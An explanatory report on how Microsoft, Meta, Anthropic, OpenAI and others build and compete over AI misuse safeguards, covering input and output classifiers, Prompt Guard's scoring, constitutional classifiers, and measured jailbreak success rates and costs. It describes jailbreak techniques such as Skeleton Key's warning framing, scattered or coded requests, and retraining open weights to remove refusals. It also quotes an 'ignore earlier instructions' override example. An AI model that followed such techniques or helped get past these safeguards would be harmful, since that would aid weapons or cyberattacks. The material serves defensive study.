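# Competition among Microsoft, Meta and other AI developers over misuse safeguards, and its effect on safety investment

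## What are misuse safeguards, and who competes to build them?

Misuse safeguards are technical measures that AI developers use to stop people from making weapons, attacking computer networks or doing other serious harm with general-purpose AI models. Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all build or sell them. The companies also compete for many of the same customers, which raises the question of whether rivalry leads them to spend more money and time on safeguards or less.

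On 3 February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had built a new system for blocking harmful answers. The newspaper said Microsoft, Meta and other large technology groups were also racing to protect against the dangers of AI. In the passage reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Makes 'Jailbreak' Advance To Stop AI Models Producing Harmful Results* (2025), the journalists wrote that the companies were racing because protective measures could help them avoid regulatory scrutiny and convince businesses to adopt AI models safely. As evidence of the race, the journalists cited Microsoft's Prompt Shields, from March 2024, and Meta's Prompt Guard, from July 2024.

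### Misuse and the layers of protection

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates it from malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as intended, and from systemic risks such as job losses. A model that deletes a customer's files by mistake has malfunctioned, while a person who gets the same model to write ransomware has misused it. Misuse also includes fraud, fake intimate images, other cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons. The most expensive safeguards are those against cyberattacks and these weapons.

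A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that a developer uses to stop a model from helping users cause harm. (Bengio and colleagues use "safeguard" more broadly, for any measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm.) But harmful and harmless requests can look the same. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the key weaknesses of national strategies against biological threats. The answer could teach a public health student or inform an attacker. Blocking a harmless request, such as the student's, is called a false refusal.

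A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Jailbreaking doesn't always require computer skills. Researchers in Italy used poetry to get past the internal controls of 31 AI systems, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). Anthropic, in proposing a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, notes that some allow only minor misbehaviour while others allow a wide range of harmful outputs.

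Developers therefore layer their safeguards, so that if one misses a harmful request, another may catch it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Before release, the developer used refusal training to teach the model to decline such requests. An input check also screens the question, usually with a classifier, a detector that judges whether text is harmful. While the model works, a monitor can scan its written-out reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. An output check then screens the answer and can stop it before the user receives the dangerous part. Finally, the provider uses account enforcement, looking for suspicious patterns in a customer's use and cutting off the people responsible.

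Developers differ in which of these layers they use, and every layer has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues note that filters need extra computing power and that closing suspicious accounts can shut out people doing useful safety research. Anthropic's system of February 2025 combined input and output checks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype wrongly refused many requests and needed a lot of computing power. A later version reduced both problems. Anthropic has since written that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

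Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and release time that a developer devotes to reducing harm. Release time counts because a finished model earns nothing from customers while its developer is still working on its protections. The Star reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI spend months on that work.

Refusal training is part of the model and goes wherever the model goes, but input checks, reasoning monitors, output checks and account enforcement are separate systems that someone has to run alongside it, and they protect people only while they are running.

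### Who sells what

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mainly sell access to closed models. Claude, the GPT series and Gemini run on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers send in requests and get answers back. The developer can therefore use every layer of safeguards, repair a weak one for all customers at once, and close accounts. OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Google has long offered a smaller open-weight family called Gemma, and in August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first since 2019.

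Meta is harder to classify because it distributes AI in several ways. It builds AI into Facebook, Instagram and other consumer products such as WhatsApp, sells developers access to models on its own servers, and earned much of its standing in AI by giving away the weights of its Llama models. In 2026 it seems to have decided model by model whether to release weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin (*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

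On 15 October, Meta gave away a large model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two desktop computers. Meta gave it additional safety training because, the company acknowledges, open weights raise considerations of their own. Most of the protection against misuse has to come from that training. Seven outside companies and platforms offered the model to customers on the first day, and each decides what checks to add. People who run the model at home don't have to add any, and they have no account that could be closed. People with the skill can also retrain the model to undo its refusals, and Meta cannot recall the copies.

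A useful comparison is Muse Wonder Full, one of Meta's strongest models, which the company had announced three days earlier. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta does not rule out that the model could reach the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats when it runs without protections. With safety training and system-level classifiers in place, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. But system-level classifiers run outside the model, so someone who downloaded the weights would not get them. An open release therefore could not guarantee all the protections on which Meta's rating depends.

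Microsoft sells cloud access to its own models and to competing models from other firms, including OpenAI, in which it is a large investor. In *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), published on 17 November, Microsoft AI advertises a coding model that reaches 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. Microsoft also offers the weights of Muse Spark Open for download. Because it earns money whichever model a customer picks, it has a reason to want safeguards that work on every model it hosts, including those it did not train.

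Amazon is also a cloud host and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. It gains when customers choose Claude, and it can gain when they run a competitor's model on Amazon's machines. Google hosts Meta's weights too, and it owns a stake in Anthropic while selling Gemini, which competes with Claude. Several of the six firms therefore profit from a rival's sales, and a failure of one company's safeguards could also hurt its investors and hosts.

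Government pressure has fallen unevenly on these companies. In June 2026 the US administration used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most capable models (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). An executive order earlier that month had included no mechanism for stopping a release. In *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, Park (2026) summarises Wired's reporting that officials wanted Anthropic's Fable model to be completely proof against jailbreaks before they would approve it. Security experts called that technically impossible. The Financial Times had suggested in 2025 that safeguards could help a company avoid scrutiny. Anthropic was by then among the developers best known for safeguards, but the government scrutinised it anyway, probably because its models were so capable.

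### What the word "race" covers

The 2025 report used one word for quite different activities. Anthropic's new system protected Anthropic's own model. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard were tools that other companies could put around whatever model they used. Both kinds of work took place amid an older contest to release the most capable model. A company can be winning one of these contests while losing another, and there is no reason to expect them to affect safety investment in the same way.

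Competition to release more capable models affects safety mainly through time pressure. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If each company trims its precautions because it expects the others to do so, the result is a race to the bottom. Competition on price can have a similar effect. A seller whose main pitch is cost per task, as Microsoft AI's was in November, has reason to scrutinize the computing power that each additional check uses.

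Yet the same contest can force a company to spend on safeguards. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A more capable model may need more protection before its maker is willing to sell it. Many developers have written this into a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which protections. Meta, for instance, says that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds its framework sets for release. A company that follows its framework has to pay for any required safeguards before it releases a stronger model, even if it is in a hurry. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, however, and companies can usually change their own.

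Competition to build stronger safeguards seems the most favorable to safety investment, since developers must invest to win. Anthropic has tried to use its safeguards as a selling point. Its information sheet for business customers cites independent research suggesting that Claude models resist jailbreaks better than other leading models. Anthropic received similar publicity in March 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that the British testing firm Holistic AI had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet a perfect score on a security evaluation.

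This only raises investment, though, if buyers can tell strong safeguards from weak ones and care about the difference. Telling them apart is hard because, as Anthropic concedes, there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. A bank that buys a chatbot also worries first about leaks and embarrassment. The people a chemical attack would hurt are not party to the contract, and buyers do not consider their losses when choosing a product. This kind of competition may well increase investment in protections that customers notice more than in those that guard against a rare catastrophe.

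Some users would even pay for fewer safeguards. Under the Slashdot repost, one reader wrote that they keep local copies of models such as those from China's DeepSeek because these run uncensored. Others replied that the downloaded models did refuse some requests, though one added that the refusals were very easy to bypass. A comment thread is weak evidence of market demand, but it shows that stronger safeguards can drive customers away as well as attract them.

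Developers that compete to have others adopt their safety tools benefit from wide use. If thousands of businesses use the same detector, its maker can spread the development cost over all of them, and small firms get a classifier they could never have built. Wide use also brings outside scrutiny. Researchers soon found ways around Meta's Prompt Guard, and fixes followed. The makers also have their own reasons to take part. Microsoft's tool makes customers more comfortable running any company's model on its cloud, while Meta's gives some protection to people who run downloaded models outside Meta's control.

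The effect on total spending is less clear. A company that can use a rival's detector may decide that it doesn't need its own safety team, in which case one firm's investment replaces another's. Sharing a detector also carries a risk, because one jailbreak that defeats it could work against every company that installs it. Bengio and colleagues warn of a similar problem with models, where a single vulnerability can spread to every application built on the same model. Most companies that adopt a detector will also want it to be cheap and fast and to cause few false refusals, but a detector can meet all of those requirements and still fail against the few attackers who are both determined and dangerous.

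## What have Microsoft, Meta and their rivals released, and how does it work?

Microsoft released two tools in 2024 that work with other companies' models as well as its own. PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) automates red-teaming, the authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. Prompt Shields is a filter that catches jailbreaks, and Microsoft's cloud customers can use it with models from many developers.

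PyRIT automates work that Microsoft's testers used to do by hand. According to *PyRIT* (2024), the company's red team had by then used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of the Copilot assistants and Microsoft's Phi-3 models. Automation helps partly because a model may refuse a dangerous request nineteen times and answer it on the twentieth, so a tester who tries once learns little. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) gives this as one reason to test at scale. Microsoft published the code so that other organisations could look for weaknesses in their own systems. Attackers can download it too, and the red team acknowledges that a more powerful tool can do more damage as well as more good.

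Prompt Shields blocks jailbreak attempts and is part of Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service that Microsoft sells. According to Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, the filter is on by default for the catalogue models that Azure hosts as a service. Because of this default, even a small company that has never heard of jailbreaks gets the filter. Customers can change how severe a problem must be before the filter acts, and Microsoft recommends the strictest setting.

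The same post disclosed a jailbreak called Skeleton Key, which Microsoft researchers tested in April and May 2024. It uses a conversation of several steps to get a model to answer harmful requests with a warning instead of refusing them. It worked on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. The researchers asked about subjects that included explosives and biological weapons, and the affected models complied fully. GPT-4 mostly resisted the attack. Microsoft told the other companies about the jailbreak before publishing, updated the software behind Copilot, set Prompt Shields to detect the attack and added the attack to PyRIT.

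The disclosure helped competitors repair their models. It also gave customers a good reason to buy a filter that sits outside the model, since refusal training had just failed in models from six companies. But Microsoft gave no figure for how often its filter, Prompt Shields, caught the attack.

### Detectors that anyone can download

Meta released its detectors for free, starting with the first Llama Guard in December 2023. This language model checks whether a request or an answer falls into any of a list of harmful categories. Prompt Guard, a much smaller model for detecting jailbreaks, followed in July 2024. Google released ShieldGemma within days of Prompt Guard. ShieldGemma does roughly the same job as Llama Guard, using a set of classifiers built on Google's Gemma 2 models to detect harassment, hate speech, sexual material and dangerous content.

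Meta updated the whole collection in April 2025. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) announced a new tool called LlamaFirewall, a second version of Prompt Guard, and Llama Guard 4, which handles images as well as text. LlamaFirewall coordinates several checks on an AI agent, a program that uses a model to take actions such as editing code or reading email.

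*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's three main parts. Prompt Guard 2 screens incoming text. A second check, which the team calls experimental, reads the agent's written-out reasoning for signs that someone else's instructions have pulled it off its task. CodeShield looks for security holes in the code an agent writes. Developers can add their own checks by writing a search pattern or a plain-language prompt. Meta runs LlamaFirewall in its own products, and Chennabasappa told Help Net Security (*LlamaFirewall*) that it works with any AI system, open or closed, whose developer can add extra security.

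Only some of what these companies have released guards against misuse by users who want to do harm. Much of LlamaFirewall protects honest users from prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. CodeShield protects people from carelessly written code.

### How a small detector works

Prompt Guard 2 is a detector that developers can place in front of any model. The larger of its two versions has 86 million parameters in its core, a tiny fraction of the number in Muse Spark Open. Meta built it on mDeBERTa, a language model that Microsoft released for anyone to use. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, which describes the first version of the detector, says that version is small enough to run without the specialised chips that large models need.

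According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta trained the detector to label text as "benign" or "malicious". The training data included public collections of harmless web text, ordinary user requests, and known jailbreaks and prompt injections. Meta added attacks that it had generated itself and attacks from red-teaming earlier versions.

The application sends each message to the detector before it reaches the main model. The detector reads up to 512 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so developers have to split longer documents into segments and scan them in parallel. It returns a score between 0 and 1. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* shows a simple greeting scoring 0.001 and an order to ignore earlier instructions and supply something unsafe scoring 1.000. The application lets the message through if the score is below a threshold. If the score is above it, the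 developer's own code handles the message, for example by blocking it, recording it or flagging the account.

The threshold is difficult to choose because a lower one catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. At the threshold where the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of the attacks in a private test, compared with 21.2% for the first version. Meta credits most of the gain to a new training method that makes the detector less likely to be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million parameters, caught 88.7% in about a fifth of the time.

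Meta also compared its detector with other firms' products on tasks for AI agents. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks with a small loss of usefulness, while the best competitor, from Protect AI, prevented 22.2%. Meta ran this test itself, so independent comparisons deserve more weight. Researchers bypassed early versions of both Prompt Guard and Prompt Shields, and the companies then fixed the weaknesses.

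Prompt Guard 2 labels a message malicious if it openly tries to override the model's instructions, whether or not the underlying request is dangerous. It should flag a child's message telling a homework assistant to forget its rules and talk like a pirate, but not a direct question about how to make a nerve agent. Blocking that question is left to the main model's refusal training or to a content classifier such as Llama Guard. A developer who installs only Prompt Guard therefore relies on the main model to refuse direct harmful requests, which are the most obvious route to misuse.

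### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic's system of February 2025 looks for dangerous content, whatever trick an attacker uses to request it. It is based on a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. In the chemical weapons version that Anthropic published, blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while allowed topics include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The rules about what to allow are there to limit false refusals, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might also block harmless chemistry questions.

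Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any cases where the first refused anyway. Anthropic creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and it has a model invent new attacks. Outside contractors supply ordinary conversations as examples of harmless use. Almost all of this is automatic, so Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples.

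Anthropic uses these examples to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier reads the user's whole request before Claude answers. The output classifier reads the answer while Claude is writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that probability crosses the threshold.

The output classifier has to learn to judge an answer that it hasn't finished reading. Let y be 1 if a complete training answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let p(t) be the classifier's estimate after t tokens. The quantity that training tries to make small is

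loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over every t of (error between p(t) and y).

The sum penalises the classifier at every position, so it learns to recognise a harmful answer early. The first term keeps it a competent language model as it learns this task, and λ sets that term's weight. As training goes on, Anthropic also moves from judging each position separately to using the highest estimate up to that point. This matches real use, where the system can't reverse a decision to stop an answer.

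### What the first version achieved

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, even counting answers with half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

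That result depends on the threshold for success. Nine reports got such answers to more than six of the ten questions, which a stricter reader might call "most". Anthropic replies that many of these participants exploited the grading more than they defeated the safeguard, because they reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or got very long answers that scored points through length. When Anthropic required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions. One participant seemed to have a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

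Anthropic also roughly estimated how much incomplete protection could help. If building a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. In its own calculation, Anthropic gave some credit for partial answers and still found a large reduction for long processes. But it assumed that the steps were equally hard and independent. A real attacker could look up the missing steps elsewhere, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

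The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's consumer site, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic's second version used Haiku, one of its smaller models, with a longer list of permitted topics and adjusted thresholds. It covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it on jailbreaks unlike those in the training data, after discarding any that failed even against a model without refusal training. Of the remaining jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against refusal training alone, compared with fewer than 5% when the classifiers were added.

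The second version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The refusal rate also depends on how much the rules cover. When Anthropic applied the same improvements to the wider rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

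In a separate test, Anthropic compared the layers by replaying a sample of prompts from participants who had tried hard to jailbreak the model. Most of these prompts were weaker than the jailbreaks in the other test. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards, and refusal training reduced that only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

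### Why small error rates matter

Because serious attacks are rare, a classifier that wrongly blocks even a fraction of a percent of harmless requests can end up blocking far more harmless requests than harmful ones. For example, a service might receive 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, then on a typical day it would stop 95 harmful requests, miss five, and block about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in 500 would be harmful.

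If the developer cuts the error rate on harmless requests to 0.05% without losing any accuracy on harmful ones, the classifier still stops 95 harmful requests but blocks only about 5,000 harmless ones, so about one in 54 blocked requests is harmful. At the 1% rate that Meta used to report Prompt Guard's results, the same service would block about 100,000 harmless requests a day. That error rate might suit a small company with a few hundred users, but it would be a serious commercial problem for a public chatbot.

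Nearly everyone whose request triggers a classifier is innocent, so developers also can't close all of those accounts. They need more evidence before acting against an account, such as a series of blocked requests on the same subject.

### A cheaper successor

In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version, Constitutional Classifiers++. Further tests had found two kinds of attack that got past the old one. In some, the attacker scattered a harmful request through harmless material and had Claude reassemble it. In others, Claude answered in a kind of code that an output classifier could not interpret without the question. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Anthropic was still worried that attackers may well find versions that reduce the quality of the answers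 less.

Anthropic's first remedy was a classifier that reads the question and the answer together, which made coded answers easier to spot. It used about 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, so Anthropic then split the work into two stages. A small classifier checked every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier could flag conversations on weak evidence because a false alarm led only to a second check, not a refusal.

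Replacing the small classifier with a linear probe reduced computation the most. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it handles each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the conversation looks. Since the model has to produce the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic calculates that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

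A single odd word can push the score up, so Anthropic trains the probe on averages over 16 tokens. In the finished system the probe watches every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For the imaginary service with 10 million requests a day, this would mean about 550,000 second checks and about 5,000 refusals.

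Anthropic compared four designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Design | Computing used (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
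| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the computing column means that the final system needs 3.5% of the computing that the old safeguard needed, which is much less than 3.5% of the computing needed to run Claude. Refusals improved less than Anthropic suggests. It compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of early 2025, but by its own figures the old system in this comparison had already reached 0.073%. Most of the progress from that system to the new one was in reducing the computing needed.

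Testers found too few weaknesses to rank the last three designs with confidence. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

OpenAI has also used two stages. According to Anthropic, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a second check that uses more compute follows. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of an attack, so an ordinary biology lesson is less likely to need the second check.

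OpenAI had meanwhile released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models from October 2025 that other developers can use as detectors. A developer writes a policy describing what to forbid and gives it to the model along with the message, and the model returns a judgement with its reasoning. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas Prompt Guard and constitutional classifiers need more training. A large model that reasons about every message is slow and expensive to run, so gpt-oss-safeguard makes more sense as a second check than as a first.

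### What Meta and Microsoft shipped in 2026

Meta's 2026 announcements were mostly about protecting its own models. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) describes filtering training data, training the model for safety and adding guardrails to the finished product. Meta used to train its models on risky situations one at a time. For Muse Spark, it turned its safety guidelines into written principles and taught the model the reasons behind them. Anthropic also uses written rules to train its classifiers, but these are detectors separate from the model that answers the user, whereas Meta uses its principles to train the answering model itself.

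In tests of the first Muse Spark without safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute to chemical or biological attacks, and rated it "high risk". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists trained refusals, systems to detect and deter people who keep trying to misuse the model, and long-term monitoring of user behaviour. Classifiers also look for cyber misuse after the fact. With these safeguards in place, Meta lowered its rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

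Meta reports that the assistant refused 98% of the harmful requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, and more than 90% when Meta wrapped the prompts in well-known jailbreaks. These attacks were fixed, but Meta says it may try ones that adapt to the model's replies. Meta doesn't disclose all of its protections, which makes attacks harder but also means that competitors can learn less from its report than from Anthropic's two papers.

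In tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, 9.0% succeeded against the model alone and 8.2% against the complete Meta AI product, so the model's own training seems to have provided most of the resistance in this domain. Anthropic found the opposite for weapons questions, where the separate classifiers mattered far more. The tests were too different to show whose approach is better, but they suggest that the most useful layer of safeguards varies with the model and the threat.

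Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) again found "high risk" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. In October, Meta released the next version, 1.2, as an open-weight model with its trained refusals but without Meta's monitoring and product guardrails.

Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder models closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta also outlined safeguards for agents that use Muse Wonder to act on a person's behalf, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*.

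Microsoft launched seven models of its own in November. The default filter it described in 2024 applies to models running as a service on Azure, so it does not cover Muse Spark Open when someone downloads the model from Microsoft and runs it on their own computers.

### Who can reuse the tools

The companies have shared very different things, from complete programs to a general description of a method.

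| Tool | What the company published | Who can reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Code | Anyone, with any model |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | A paid service | Azure customers |
| Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | Weights | Anyone who accepts Meta's licence, but the very largest companies need permission |
| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | Code | Anyone, with any model |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Weights | Anyone who accepts Google's terms |
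| Constitutional classifiers (Anthropic) | The method and test results, with some details held back | Any developer able to build its own version |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Weights | Anyone, under a standard open-source licence |
| Muse Spark's protections (Meta) | A partial description and test results | Nobody directly, apart from the refusals in the open-weight version |

Meta's licence unusually requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out to ask for permission, which Meta can refuse. Several of the few companies that large compete with Meta. The condition probably does little harm to safety, since companies of that size can build their own detectors. Everyone else gets Prompt Guard free but without any warranty, so a business that installs it bears the loss if it misses an attack.

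Although Meta and Microsoft are rivals, they use each other's work. Meta's Prompt Guard is built on a Microsoft language model, and Microsoft lists Prompt Guard in its Azure catalogue, where it is a free alternative to Microsoft's own Prompt Shields.

Anthropic's method is harder for other developers to adopt. They would have to write their own rules, generate the examples and train the classifiers, and Anthropic left out some details to avoid helping attackers. The linear probe also needs access to a model's activations, which a business renting a closed model over the internet never sees. Whoever runs the model can build a probe, but has to train a new one for each model. This makes the probe, the cheapest of these safeguards, one of the hardest to sell or give to anyone else.

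A downloadable detector is easy to share, but with an open-weight model it protects only those who choose to run it. To use Prompt Guard with Muse Spark Open at home, a person has to add code that sends each message to the detector and stops if the score is too high. The model works just as well without that code.

A bank that runs an open-weight model for its customers has good reason to add the detector, because the attacks come from outside and the bank controls the server where the check runs. Someone who downloads the same model to plan a chemical attack also controls whether the check runs, and will not install a filter against themselves.

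Removing the model's built-in refusals requires retraining, which Meta's release made easier. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced that the model came with support for further training, both on examples and by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An attacker could use this support to remove the refusals, just as a hospital could use it to teach the model its own procedures.

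## How well do the safeguards hold, and how far apart are the developers?

Experts can need weeks to break the safeguards on the best-protected models, while those on the worst-protected models fail in minutes. The time needed depends on the developer and the kind of harm the attacker intends.

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had jailbroken every model it had tried to break. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) still reported real progress. Jailbreaking one model took about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Jailbreaking another, released six months later, took the institute's team more than seven hours. Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking, and the institute's attackers were also improving, so the figures may understate how much the safeguards had improved.

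Model capability explains little of this. The institute ran a contest with Gray Swan, a security company, and compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies credits targeted work instead, such as separate classifiers and extra training. A developer who wants strong safeguards therefore has to invest in them specifically.

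The companies have spread their work on safeguards unevenly. Getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for the biological requests that its developer had concentrated on, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours, but Davies did not name the companies.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

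Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried the same attacks on four developers' models and named the developers in the results, published as *AI Security Leaderboard*. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The rest, which outside specialists reviewed, ask for technical details with little or no innocent use. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, drafted most of the requests.

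FAR.AI first made each request ten times without a jailbreak. Claude answered none of the 360 prompts, GPT and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15. A customer who tried a few dangerous questions might therefore conclude that all four models were about equally safe.

The attacks combined 67 techniques, almost none of which work alone. Most were adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Some put the request inside a story or a claim of authority, some disguise the text, and some press the model further after it replies. FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave, interviewed in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, compared many of the most effective techniques to tricking a gullible person.

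More than 100 million combinations are possible. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work but not tailoring them to any model. FAR.AI first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. It tested attacks that succeeded on at least half of these on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on half of the new requests on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one or more domains. Automatic graders counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the request, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

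| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The red-teamer's experience greatly raised the success rate against the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini the share rose from about 2% to 46%. Both methods succeeded most in the same domains, so the expert was mainly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. The expert found no universal jailbreaks for Claude or GPT. Tests two weeks earlier had also found none for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

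The 75% threshold makes the gap look wider than average success rates would. An attack that works on 60% of requests to one model and 80% of requests to another counts as a universal jailbreak only for the second. The threshold makes sense for an attacker who needs many answers in a row, but one who needs only one or two could use an attack that FAR.AI discarded.

FAR.AI also checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Jailbreaks can make a model less accurate, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. Gleave described conflicting research on this. A group at ETH Zurich measured accuracy losses of up to 92%, while newer work at Anthropic found that the loss nearly disappears in the latest models. Gleave advises against relying on lost accuracy for protection.

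### From a success rate to a price

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 in the table by dividing what it spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 attacking Grok and $5,000 attacking Gemini. These averages are a flawed measure of what an attacker would have to spend, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of the 63 found for Grok may be small variations on one idea.

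An appendix to the study therefore estimates the cost for an attacker who stops after one success. This attacker picks combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least four succeed, the attacker tries the combination on more requests, up to 103 in total, to confirm that it is reliable. FAR.AI chose 103 because it is the smallest number of requests that gives a 5% chance of accepting an attack with a true success rate of 75% and an 80% chance of accepting one with a true success rate of 85%.

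The expected cost is then

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy.

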